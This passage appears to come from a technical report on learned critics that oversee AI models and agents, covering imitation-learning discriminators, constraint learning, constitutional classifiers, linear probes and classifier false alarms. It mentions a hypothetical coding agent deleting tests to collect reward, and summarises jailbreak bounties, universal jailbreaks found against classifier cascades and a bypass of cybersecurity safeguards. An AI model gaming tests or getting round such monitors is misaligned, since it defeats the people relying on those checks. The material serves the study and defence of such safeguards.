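*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that used camera images. The discriminator learned from 100 human demonstrations of lifting a red block. It worked well when the red block was alone. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. It scored 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, misclassifying them as the agent's. Keeping some demonstrations out of training is therefore an easy way to detect the fault.

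General-purpose regularization cannot fix this, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to evaluate the lifting. Żołna and colleagues propose a method called TRAIL, which uses the first ten frames of each episode, when almost nothing relevant to the task has happened. Any feature that separates the expert's early frames from the agent's must therefore be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on these frames is 50% or higher, TRAIL reverses its training objective on them, so it unlearns the features it was using. TRAIL also ends the agent's episodes early once they start to go well, so that success stays more common in the expert's data than in the agent's.

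With the extra blocks present and images randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured, TRAIL earned about 180 points out of 200, while cutting episodes short without the early-frame remedy earned about 30. Without the image alterations, TRAIL earned only about 10, so the early-frame remedy is not enough by itself.

A discriminator that compares engineers' sessions with an agent's could make the same mistake by relying on typing errors or the time of day. The opening lines of each session might serve as the early frames, but only if they contain no behaviour that matters. If careful engineers begin by checking that a backup exists, using them this way would teach the critic to ignore the check.

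### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, so an agent can often earn more by taking longer. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and the reward is 1.10. The step back earns nothing because the expert never takes it. If each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The agent's detour earns 2.44, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to drop the detour.

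Using ln D instead causes the opposite problem. That reward is never positive, so an agent may gain by ending the episode as soon as it can.

The bias can also make a useless critic look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop with D fixed at 0.5 for every action, as if the discriminator had learned nothing. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, because a constant reward for every step rewarded it for not falling over. A run with an untrained critic is therefore a useful baseline for testing any claim that a critic has learned something.

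The bias arises because the algorithms implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add a "finished" state and let the discriminator learn its reward. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator learns to reward the finished state because it is typical of the expert. In two robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, training with −ln(1 − D) failed completely without this change and quickly succeeded with it.

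### Unstable training

Training can be unstable because each update to the agent changes what the discriminator has to learn, and each update to the discriminator changes the agent's reward. How unstable it is depends partly on the formula that turns D into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) searched for a better formula automatically, using a language model to repeatedly combine existing formulas into new ones. They trained an agent with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's.

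Write ℓ for ln(p_expert/p_agent). The standard reward, −ln(1 − D), is then ln(1 + e^ℓ). The formula that won the search was

0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

For a perfectly trained discriminator, sigmoid(ℓ) is simply D. The second factor, tanh(ℓ) + 1, rises from 0 to 2 as ℓ increases, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. With densities of 0.08 and 0.02, the reward is 0.75. When ℓ is −2, which Chirra and colleagues found to be typical of nearly random behaviour, the reward is 0.002. The standard formula gives 1.61 and 0.13 respectively, so random behaviour earns about 8% of the good action's reward under the standard formula and 0.3% under the new one. The researchers think this is why training became steadier. Two simpler formulas that also stay between 0 and 1 did worse, so the limits alone do not explain the improvement.

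On Space Invaders, the new formula brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than the standard one did, and raised its score by 12.5%. It also did well on games and control tasks that the search had not used. But when Chirra and colleagues tried five ways of training the discriminator on three games, the new formula beat the standard one with only three of the five. With a technique that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, the new formula scored 0.80 and the standard one 0.32, where 1 is the expert's level. With no regularization, the new formula scored 0.80 and the standard one 0.85. The new formula also has no theoretical guarantees, because it does not correspond to any standard measure of the distance between two distributions. It is easy to try, but the discriminator's regularization seems to matter at least as much as the choice of formula.

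### Human and artificial demonstrations

Ho and Ermon used trained agents as experts, as did Chirra and colleagues and much of the other research in this area. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, and found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones.

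With artificial demonstrations, the best reward was ln D − ln(1 − D), and showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the situations usually helped. With human demonstrations, −ln(1 − D) worked better, and showing the actions made results worse. Human demonstrations also required smaller discriminators, slower learning and more regularization, which suggests that a discriminator easily overfits to a person's quirks.

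People pause to think, and they may act differently in the same situation on different days. In these experiments they also stopped when they thought the task was finished, while the agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The agent could therefore never match them perfectly. The reward ln D − ln(1 − D) has no lower limit, so a perfect discriminator would impose an unlimited penalty for a single action that the person never took. With −ln(1 − D), the reward for that action would be zero.

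Only two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had human demonstrations, so the settings may not hold elsewhere. The practical lesson more likely to hold is that anyone who plans to train a critic on human demonstrations should also use human demonstrations to choose its design.

### Recovering the constraint itself

A discriminator learns an expert's behaviour as a whole, without separating the task from the limits the expert respects. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to recover the limits alone, so that they can apply to new tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that, where safety is critical, an explicit set of unsafe states is more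 useful than a penalty the agent can trade against its reward.

Kim and colleagues' method assumes that the task reward is known. If the expert could have received more reward by taking some action but did not take it, the action is probably forbidden.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when all the tests pass and loses one point per step. It can delete the tests in one step, repair the fault in four, or upgrade an outside library in six. An engineer demonstrating the task repairs the fault. Deleting the tests would have earned more, so it is probably forbidden. Upgrading the library would have earned less, so the engineer had no reason to do it even if it was allowed. The demonstration therefore fits "never delete tests" and "never delete tests or upgrade libraries" equally well.

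Demonstrations alone cannot identify the constraint an expert was following, because more than one constraint fits them. One that always fits is "forbid everything the expert did not do". It allows every demonstrated action and explains why the expert passed up every higher-reward alternative. Learning algorithms tend towards it because a constraint scores well in training if it penalises what the agent does and spares what the expert does, and an agent that explores will eventually do nearly everything.

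Kim and colleagues describe a rival method that deliberately adopts the strictest constraint, treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe and letting the agent only mix behaviours from the demonstrations. The method does not need to know the task reward, but the agent may do very badly on a new task.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

In the coding example, a second task could show whether upgrading the library is allowed. Suppose the fault lies in the library, and the only alternative to upgrading is a workaround that takes ten steps. If the engineer upgrades the library, upgrading is allowed. If the engineer chooses the workaround, upgrading is probably forbidden. This works only if the same constraint applies to both tasks and the engineer knew about both options.

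Kim and colleagues implement this idea by alternating between two steps. First, they train an agent on each task under the current constraint, adjusting the size of the penalty with a multiplier as in a constrained decision process. Then they pool the data from all tasks and learn a new constraint, a network trained to assign higher costs to the agents' behaviour than to the experts'.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Experts that knew where the walls were demonstrated ten routes, and the learner never interacted with the real maze. A network trained on one route predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten routes together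 approximately recovered the walls.

One task can be enough to learn a constraint that has a simple form. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit from a single task after restricting the learned constraint to a linear function of speed.

Identifying an arbitrary constraint with certainty takes far more data. The proof requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must have kept each expert from earning a higher reward. A grid with 100 squares and four possible moves would need 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this goal unrealistic and prove a weaker result. Given enough training tasks, an agent trained under the learned constraint will on average be nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from the same distribution. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many training tasks. Because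 the guarantee is an average, the agent could still be unsafe on an unusual task.

### Constraints that depend on the brakes

Demonstrations from more tasks do not remove every ambiguity. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two sets of states. The *failure set* contains only states in which failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains states from which failure is inevitable.

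Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 20 metres per second, with no room to steer, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so a careful driver at that speed never gets closer than 25 metres. The driving looks the same whether the driver's rule is "do not hit the tree" or "do not get so close that you cannot avoid hitting the tree". Qadri and colleagues prove that the two rules always have the same best policies, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the driver is following.

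They also prove that an idealised algorithm will learn the tube rather than the failure set. It scores each state by ln(p_agent/p_expert), which uses the inverse of the discriminator's density ratio. The expert never enters the tube, so p_expert is zero there and the score is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Any safe state that the expert never visits would also get an infinite score, so the constraint would again forbid everything the expert did not do.

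In simulations with about 200 tasks, cars drove around a circular obstacle, and the learned constraint resembled the tube that the researchers had calculated separately. The tube was larger for a car with weaker controls and almost the same as the obstacle for a very agile car. Qadri and colleagues note that agile systems are common in this field, which gave the impression that these methods recover the failure set itself.

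A learned constraint may therefore be wrong for a system with different dynamics. A car that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres to stop, so a constraint learned from it would needlessly keep the first car out of the zone between 25 and 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues say that a constraint learned from a very agile car transfers well to a clumsier one, but they assume that the clumsier car is trained under that constraint and so learns to brake early. A filter that checks only the current state can't make the car brake early. With a constraint learned from the first car, it would trigger at 25 metres, which is too late for the weaker car because it needs 50.

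Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The resulting set should come close to the true failure set, but they have not tested this.

For a software agent, the nearest equivalent of brakes is the ability to undo a mistake. Engineers with hourly backups may delete a database table without much thought, and a critic trained on their sessions would allow the same deletion on a server with no backups. Training it on engineers without backups would make it block deletions that are harmless where backups exist. The proofs concern physical control, but in both settings a careful expert's actions depend on which mistakes the expert can recover from. The critic should therefore either take the state of the backups as an input or learn from sessions where engineers could undo mistakes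 in the same ways the agent will be able to.

### Looking for a rival constraint

Before relying on a learned constraint, a developer should ask whether a different constraint would explain all the demonstrations equally well but give different results in cases that matter.

One way to find out is for the developer to build two extreme constraints and run both on logs from the agent that the critic will govern. The permissive constraint forbids only actions the expert did not take even though they would have earned more reward, while the strict one forbids everything the expert did not do. Because no two sessions are identical, someone must first decide which actions count as the same, for instance whether upgrading one library shows that upgrading another is allowed. Comparing two networks trained from different random starting points is easier but is a weaker test, since both may learn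 the same wrong constraint.

Many of the disagreements will be harmless, such as whether the agent may read a file that no engineer happened to open. Others will matter, such as whether it may upgrade a library on a live server. For each disagreement that matters, the developer can look for a task in which the disputed action would earn the highest reward, and record what an expert does.

Sometimes no such task exists, because a careful expert would behave the same way under either constraint, as the driver does near the tree. More demonstrations will not help then, so someone has to state the limit in words.

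## Training the critic from a written policy

A *constitutional classifier* is a learned critic trained from a written policy. People list what to allow and what to block, a language model invents many examples of both, and a second model learns to tell them apart. Unlike demonstrations, which show only acceptable behaviour, these examples can include unacceptable behaviour, even kinds so rare that nobody has a record of them.

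People still write the policy, and the classifier learns how to apply it to cases the policy does not list, such as a forbidden question asked in another language.

### From a list to a threshold

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed the method at Anthropic to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call the list a constitution, though it is separate from the one Anthropic uses to train Claude itself. For chemical weapons, one half of the list describes harmful content, such as purifying restricted chemicals or getting around export controls. The other half describes harmless content, such as school chemistry, common medicines and food preservation. The list becomes a classifier in five steps:

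1. A language model without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests writes requests for every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would mislead the classifier.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known attacks, so that the classifier does not come to rely on particular wording.
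4. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune a language model to predict each example's label.
5. They choose a threshold, which is the score above which the system blocks.

Sharma and colleagues call a list of permitted categories essential for limiting false alarms. If every chemistry example in the training set were harmful, a classifier could score well by blocking all chemistry. Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

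The first system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The second has the harder job. Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to give a score after every token (a word or part of a word), although its training label describes the complete answer. Write s_t for its score after token t, between 0 and 1. The prediction that training corrects is

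p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first each score counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts, as in real use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops the answer at the second token, even though the third score is below the threshold.

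Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Somebody has to choose that limit, as with d in a constrained decision process.

The training data also reflect how the model that wrote the examples interpreted the policy. If the policy is as ambiguous as the OpenAI specification that Zhang and colleagues tested, the classifier will learn that one interpretation and apply it confidently. It therefore makes sense for the people who wrote the policy to read a sample of the examples, especially borderline ones, before anyone trains on them.

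### What the first generation achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions. Nobody found an attack that drew out all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

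The researchers then built an improved version of the classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Compute costs rose by 23.7%.

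The researchers kept only attacks that worked against a model with no safety training, so the 86% does not describe ordinary misuse. The 0.38 points come from a fairly narrow policy. With the wider weapons policy from the first test, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. False alarms were also more noticeable among chemistry questions than the overall figure suggests.

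Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025. No one defeated it in the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had feedback from an automatic grader, which real attackers would not have, but the result still shows that the classifiers could be broken.

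All these tests used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions. The results are a good guide to judging an agent's actions only when the text the classifier reads includes what makes an action unacceptable. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in any conversation, but whether deleting a branch is fine or disastrous depends on what the user wanted.

### Reading the request and the answer together

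Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attacks on the first generation of classifiers often worked by making a request or an answer look harmless to a classifier that read only one of them. The answer classifier gave the same words the same score whatever question they answered, so it had a null space, in the language of inverse problems. Its replacement, an *exchange classifier*, reads the request together with the answer as the answer is generated. This removes part of the null space but uses 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

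A *cascade* reduces cost by having a cheap classifier read every exchange and pass suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The cheap classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap model cost a third as much to run as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 times the cost of using the expensive model every time. The cheap model accounted for 77% of that average, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

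They found it in the model under guard. A language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations and turns it into a probability:

p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the activations at token t, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ is a function that converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model already calculates ψ_t, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

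A simple probe of this kind did poorly until the researchers changed its training in two ways. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the error at each token by exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score before σ converts it. If an answer scores −3 while it is harmless and 2 once it turns harmful, the weights are in the ratio e⁻³ to e², so the harmless opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the harmful part gets 99.3%. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless, even though the whole exchange is labelled "harmful". In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any confident false alarm.

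Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose data was not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because the probe's scores differed from the classifier's more than a second classifier's scores did. They chose how to weight the two scores using the same test data, so the results may slightly overstate how well the combination works.

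In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system decides those cases using a combined score of 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. Of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reach the second stage and the system refuses about 50. The weakness of any cascade is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second.

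| System | Compute relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none of them got all eight answers.

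The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute for a system guarding Claude Opus 4, against 23.7% for the first generation. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability. At the first system's rate, they would have turned up between three and four, so the difference could partly be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with great effort and automated tools.

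Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the rise in refusals that a chemical weapons policy caused in 5,000 conversations. The second is the share of traffic that a system with a wider policy flagged during a month's trial in the background of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A closer comparison is the fall from 0.073% to 0.050% in the table, which is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, in exchange for using much less compute.

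### Classifiers that read the policy each time

A classifier can also receive the policy along with each case and judge whether the case violates it, as the one in Claude Code does. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models of this kind. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could use one of these models to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site could use one to find fake reviews, without collecting training data. The developer can change the policy by editing its text.

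OpenAI says this approach does especially well when the harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed. It also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, and may be preferable for complex risks. It gives no figures for that comparison, so "tens of thousands" is a rough guide and the number will vary with the policy.

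The other drawback is the compute required. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total compute for reasoning about safety. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and the reasoning model reads only that. This is also a cascade, with the model that reads the policy as its second stage.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score 47%. The report also warns that a model's written reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect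 the policy it was given. Developers can use the reasoning to spot unclear wording in a policy, but it doesn't prove that the model followed the policy.

Changing the policy text can improve a critic without retraining it. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 public examples, rewarding it for reaching the right verdict after writing out its reasoning. They tested it on a dataset it had not trained on and measured F1, which combines the share of violations caught (recall) with the share of flags that are correct. With its usual list of categories, the model scored 0.772, the same as LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier with a fixed list. When the researchers gave it the test's own categories, with no further training, it scored 0.823. On the deliberately deceptive prompts in the test, its score rose from 0.668 to 0.717.

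So a more accurate policy improved the verdicts without further training. But in practice, developers aren't given the exact categories by which others will later judge their system. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on users knowing what they want to block and being able to describe it.

One direct comparison favours training a classifier over prompting one. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to classify with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples. The trained classifiers were built from a smaller model, but they stopped more attacks than any of the prompted versions, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. Those models date from 2024, and a current one would probably judge better from a prompt, though it would still cost far more per exchange than a probe.

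A policy reader therefore seems the better choice while the policy is still changing, because its disagreements with human reviewers show which sentences need rewriting. Once the wording has settled, developers can use the policy to generate training data for a cheaper classifier, if there is enough traffic to justify the work.

### Fable 5 and its false alarms

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and accepted that some flagged requests would be harmless.

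For some users the effect was far larger. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rerouting rate was 100%.

In many of these reroutes, the classifiers worked as intended. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from useful ones precisely enough. A classifier that sent a pupil's harmless question about cell division to Opus was therefore applying the policy correctly. Anthropic also set its thresholds to catch a band of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The 5% therefore includes justified reroutes, harmless requests that the policy or the margin covered on purpose, and requests the classifiers misread. Better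 training on the same policy can reduce only the misreadings.

The 5% also isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because the 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of exchanges. If every session had 100 exchanges and flags fell at random, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect 4.9% of sessions. This calculation only illustrates the effect of the unit. It can't show which system is more accurate, because real flags cluster in certain conversations and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

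Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic loosened its classifier's restrictions on biology. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology reroutes fell by about 85%. Users could now expect far fewer reroutes for questions about symptoms or laboratory results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. A policy reader, which applies the written policy directly, would not have needed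 retraining, but staff would still have had to rewrite the constitution and consult experts.

The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which it elsewhere describes as 60% fewer false positives. But the policy also changed, and now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to exploit them. Intervening when someone asks the model to look for vulnerabilities, which was correct under the old policy, would now count as a false positive. Some of the 60% reduction therefore comes from permitting more, and the announcement does not specify how much.

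Raising the threshold is also an easy way to reduce false alarms, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no recall figure with the 85%. Judging a change like this requires false-alarm and recall figures from the same test.

The safeguards still restrict some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current model, says that flagged cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models, and that affected teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. Verifying who is asking can help where a better classifier could not, because it gives the system information that the text of a request does not contain.

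### Traffic the classifiers never saw

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, for eleven months, its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Citing the company's risk report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with models without this protection from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors did not screen well enough to keep out malicious applicants.

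The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of the problem. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these and deliberate safety testing for 378, which left 62. That is somewhat reassuring, but Sonnet 5 may have missed others, and the review came months later, too late to block any answers.

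A smaller fault of the same type had appeared in the first bounty programme. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until Sharma and colleagues discovered that the surrounding software was sending out up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

Both failures affect how much protection an accurate critic provides, but neither is evidence about the accuracy of learned critics, since the same setting could just as easily have switched off a hand-written filter. The share of harmful requests that a system stops is the share that reaches the classifier multiplied by the classifier's recall. A classifier with 95% recall that checks 80% of harmful requests stops 76% of them. Improving its recall to 99% would raise that to only 79%, while checking all the requests with recall still at 95% would raise it to 95%.

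Test sets cannot reveal this kind of gap, because they go straight to the classifier. A developer can look for it by regularly testing every route into the model, including internal tools and contractors' platforms, with a request that the classifier is known to block, and raising an alarm if no block appears in the logs.

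## How expressive the critic should be

After choosing the training examples, a developer has to decide how *expressive* the critic should be, meaning how many ways of scoring it can learn. A critic that is not expressive enough cannot learn distinctions that matter, but one that is too expressive can also learn accidental features of its training examples. Researchers in image reconstruction have studied this trade-off by training models with about 10,000 to 80 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and comparing them with the same hand-made rule, total variation (TV).

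### A critic trained on images

The adversarial regularizer of Lunz and colleagues is a discriminator for images. It learns from a set of real images and a set of crude reconstructions, which come from inverting measurements directly. The two sets need not match, so nobody has to know the true image behind any particular measurement. Write Ψ(x) for the critic's score of an image x. Training minimises

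(average of Ψ over real images) − (average of Ψ over crude reconstructions) + μ · (average of (‖∇Ψ‖ − 1)₊²).

The first two terms push the scores of real images down and those of crude reconstructions up. The third is the *gradient penalty*, where ‖∇Ψ‖ is how fast the score changes as the image changes, and the subscript + means that only the excess above 1 counts. Without this term, the critic could keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, without getting any better at telling the images apart. The penalty applies at random points on the straight lines between real images and crude reconstructions, and μ sets its weight. It approximately enforces a Lipschitz bound of 1, so changing an image by one unit changes its score by at most about one.

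The discriminators used in imitation learning keep training as the agent improves. This critic stops training and then serves, frozen, as the regularizer. The solver starts from the crude reconstruction and repeats

x ← x − ε∇(‖Ax − y‖² + λΨ(x)),

a small step of size ε in the direction that lowers the sum fastest.

The limit on steepness also helps to set λ. At the true image, the data term has a steepness of 2‖Aᵀe‖, where e is the measurement noise and Aᵀ maps it back into the image. The critic's steepness is close to 1, so weighting it by λ gives a steepness of about λ. The two terms balance if λ is about 2‖Aᵀe‖, so Lunz and colleagues set λ to the average of that quantity and did no further tuning.

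They tested the critic by removing noise from photographs. The usual measure of success is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). It equals 10·log₁₀(r²/MSE), where r is the range of pixel values and MSE is the mean squared error. A PSNR 10 dB higher means a tenth of the squared error, and 3 dB higher means about half.

The noisy photographs had a PSNR of 20.3 dB, which TV raised to 26.3 dB and the adversarial regularizer to 28.2 dB. The critic's 1.9 dB lead over TV corresponds to a squared error about 35% lower (10^(−0.19) ≈ 0.65). The comparison was fair, because TV's weight was tuned for the best PSNR. A network trained on matching pairs of noisy and clean images reached 28.8 dB, but such pairs are often unavailable in medicine. On simulated CT scans of lungs, the critic led TV by 2.5 to 2.8 dB.

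### Where training leaves the critic free

Lunz and colleagues also proved that one small step down the critic's slope brings the crude reconstructions closer to real images. They measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the images in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Under mild conditions, this distance shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of step size, and no other critic with the same limit on steepness shrinks it faster. The proof assumes a perfectly trained critic.

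The theorem concerns the images as a group, so an individual image can still move the wrong way. In the two-pixel example, where one pixel or the other is always dark, suppose the true image is (10, 0) and the crude reconstruction is (4, 6). The nearest image with a dark pixel is (0, 6), so the critic's step lowers the first pixel when it should raise it. The result looks more like a real image but is further from the true one.

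More important for the choice of critic, according to the same paper, is that training does not determine the critic's scores away from the training data. Suppose each image is described by a single brightness value, which is 0 for every real image and 3 for every crude reconstruction. The best critic gives real images a score of 0 and crude reconstructions a score of 3, and its score rises steadily in between. At a brightness of 10, any score from −4 to 10 respects the limit on steepness and gives the same training loss. A critic that gives a score of −4 there rates a wildly wrong image as better than a real one, which scores 0.

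The solver can run into such gaps in practice. Lunz and colleagues note that partly finished reconstructions resemble neither the real images nor the crude ones. Adding some of them to the training set improved results in early trials, but choosing which to add was delicate. Where there are no training examples, the critic's score depends on the form of the network, and restricting that form is another way to limit the damage from these gaps.

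### From convex to unrestricted critics

The strictest common restriction is to make the critic *convex*, which means that its score halfway between two images is never higher than the average of their scores. With the usual data term, a solver that can't lower the objective by any small change has then found a best answer. TV is convex. But a convex critic can't represent the rule that exactly one of two pixels is dark and it can be either. If it gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) a score of 0, it must give (5, 5) a score of 0 or less. Similarly, a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a convex critic of the car's position that accepts both must also accept driving into the obstacle.

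The simplest learned critics are similar to TV, which uses two fixed filters to measure horizontal and vertical differences between pixels. A *convex ridge regularizer* learns its filters and the curve that turns each filter's response into a penalty. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (Hertrich, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 filters of 13 by 13 pixels each, few enough for a person to look at every one.

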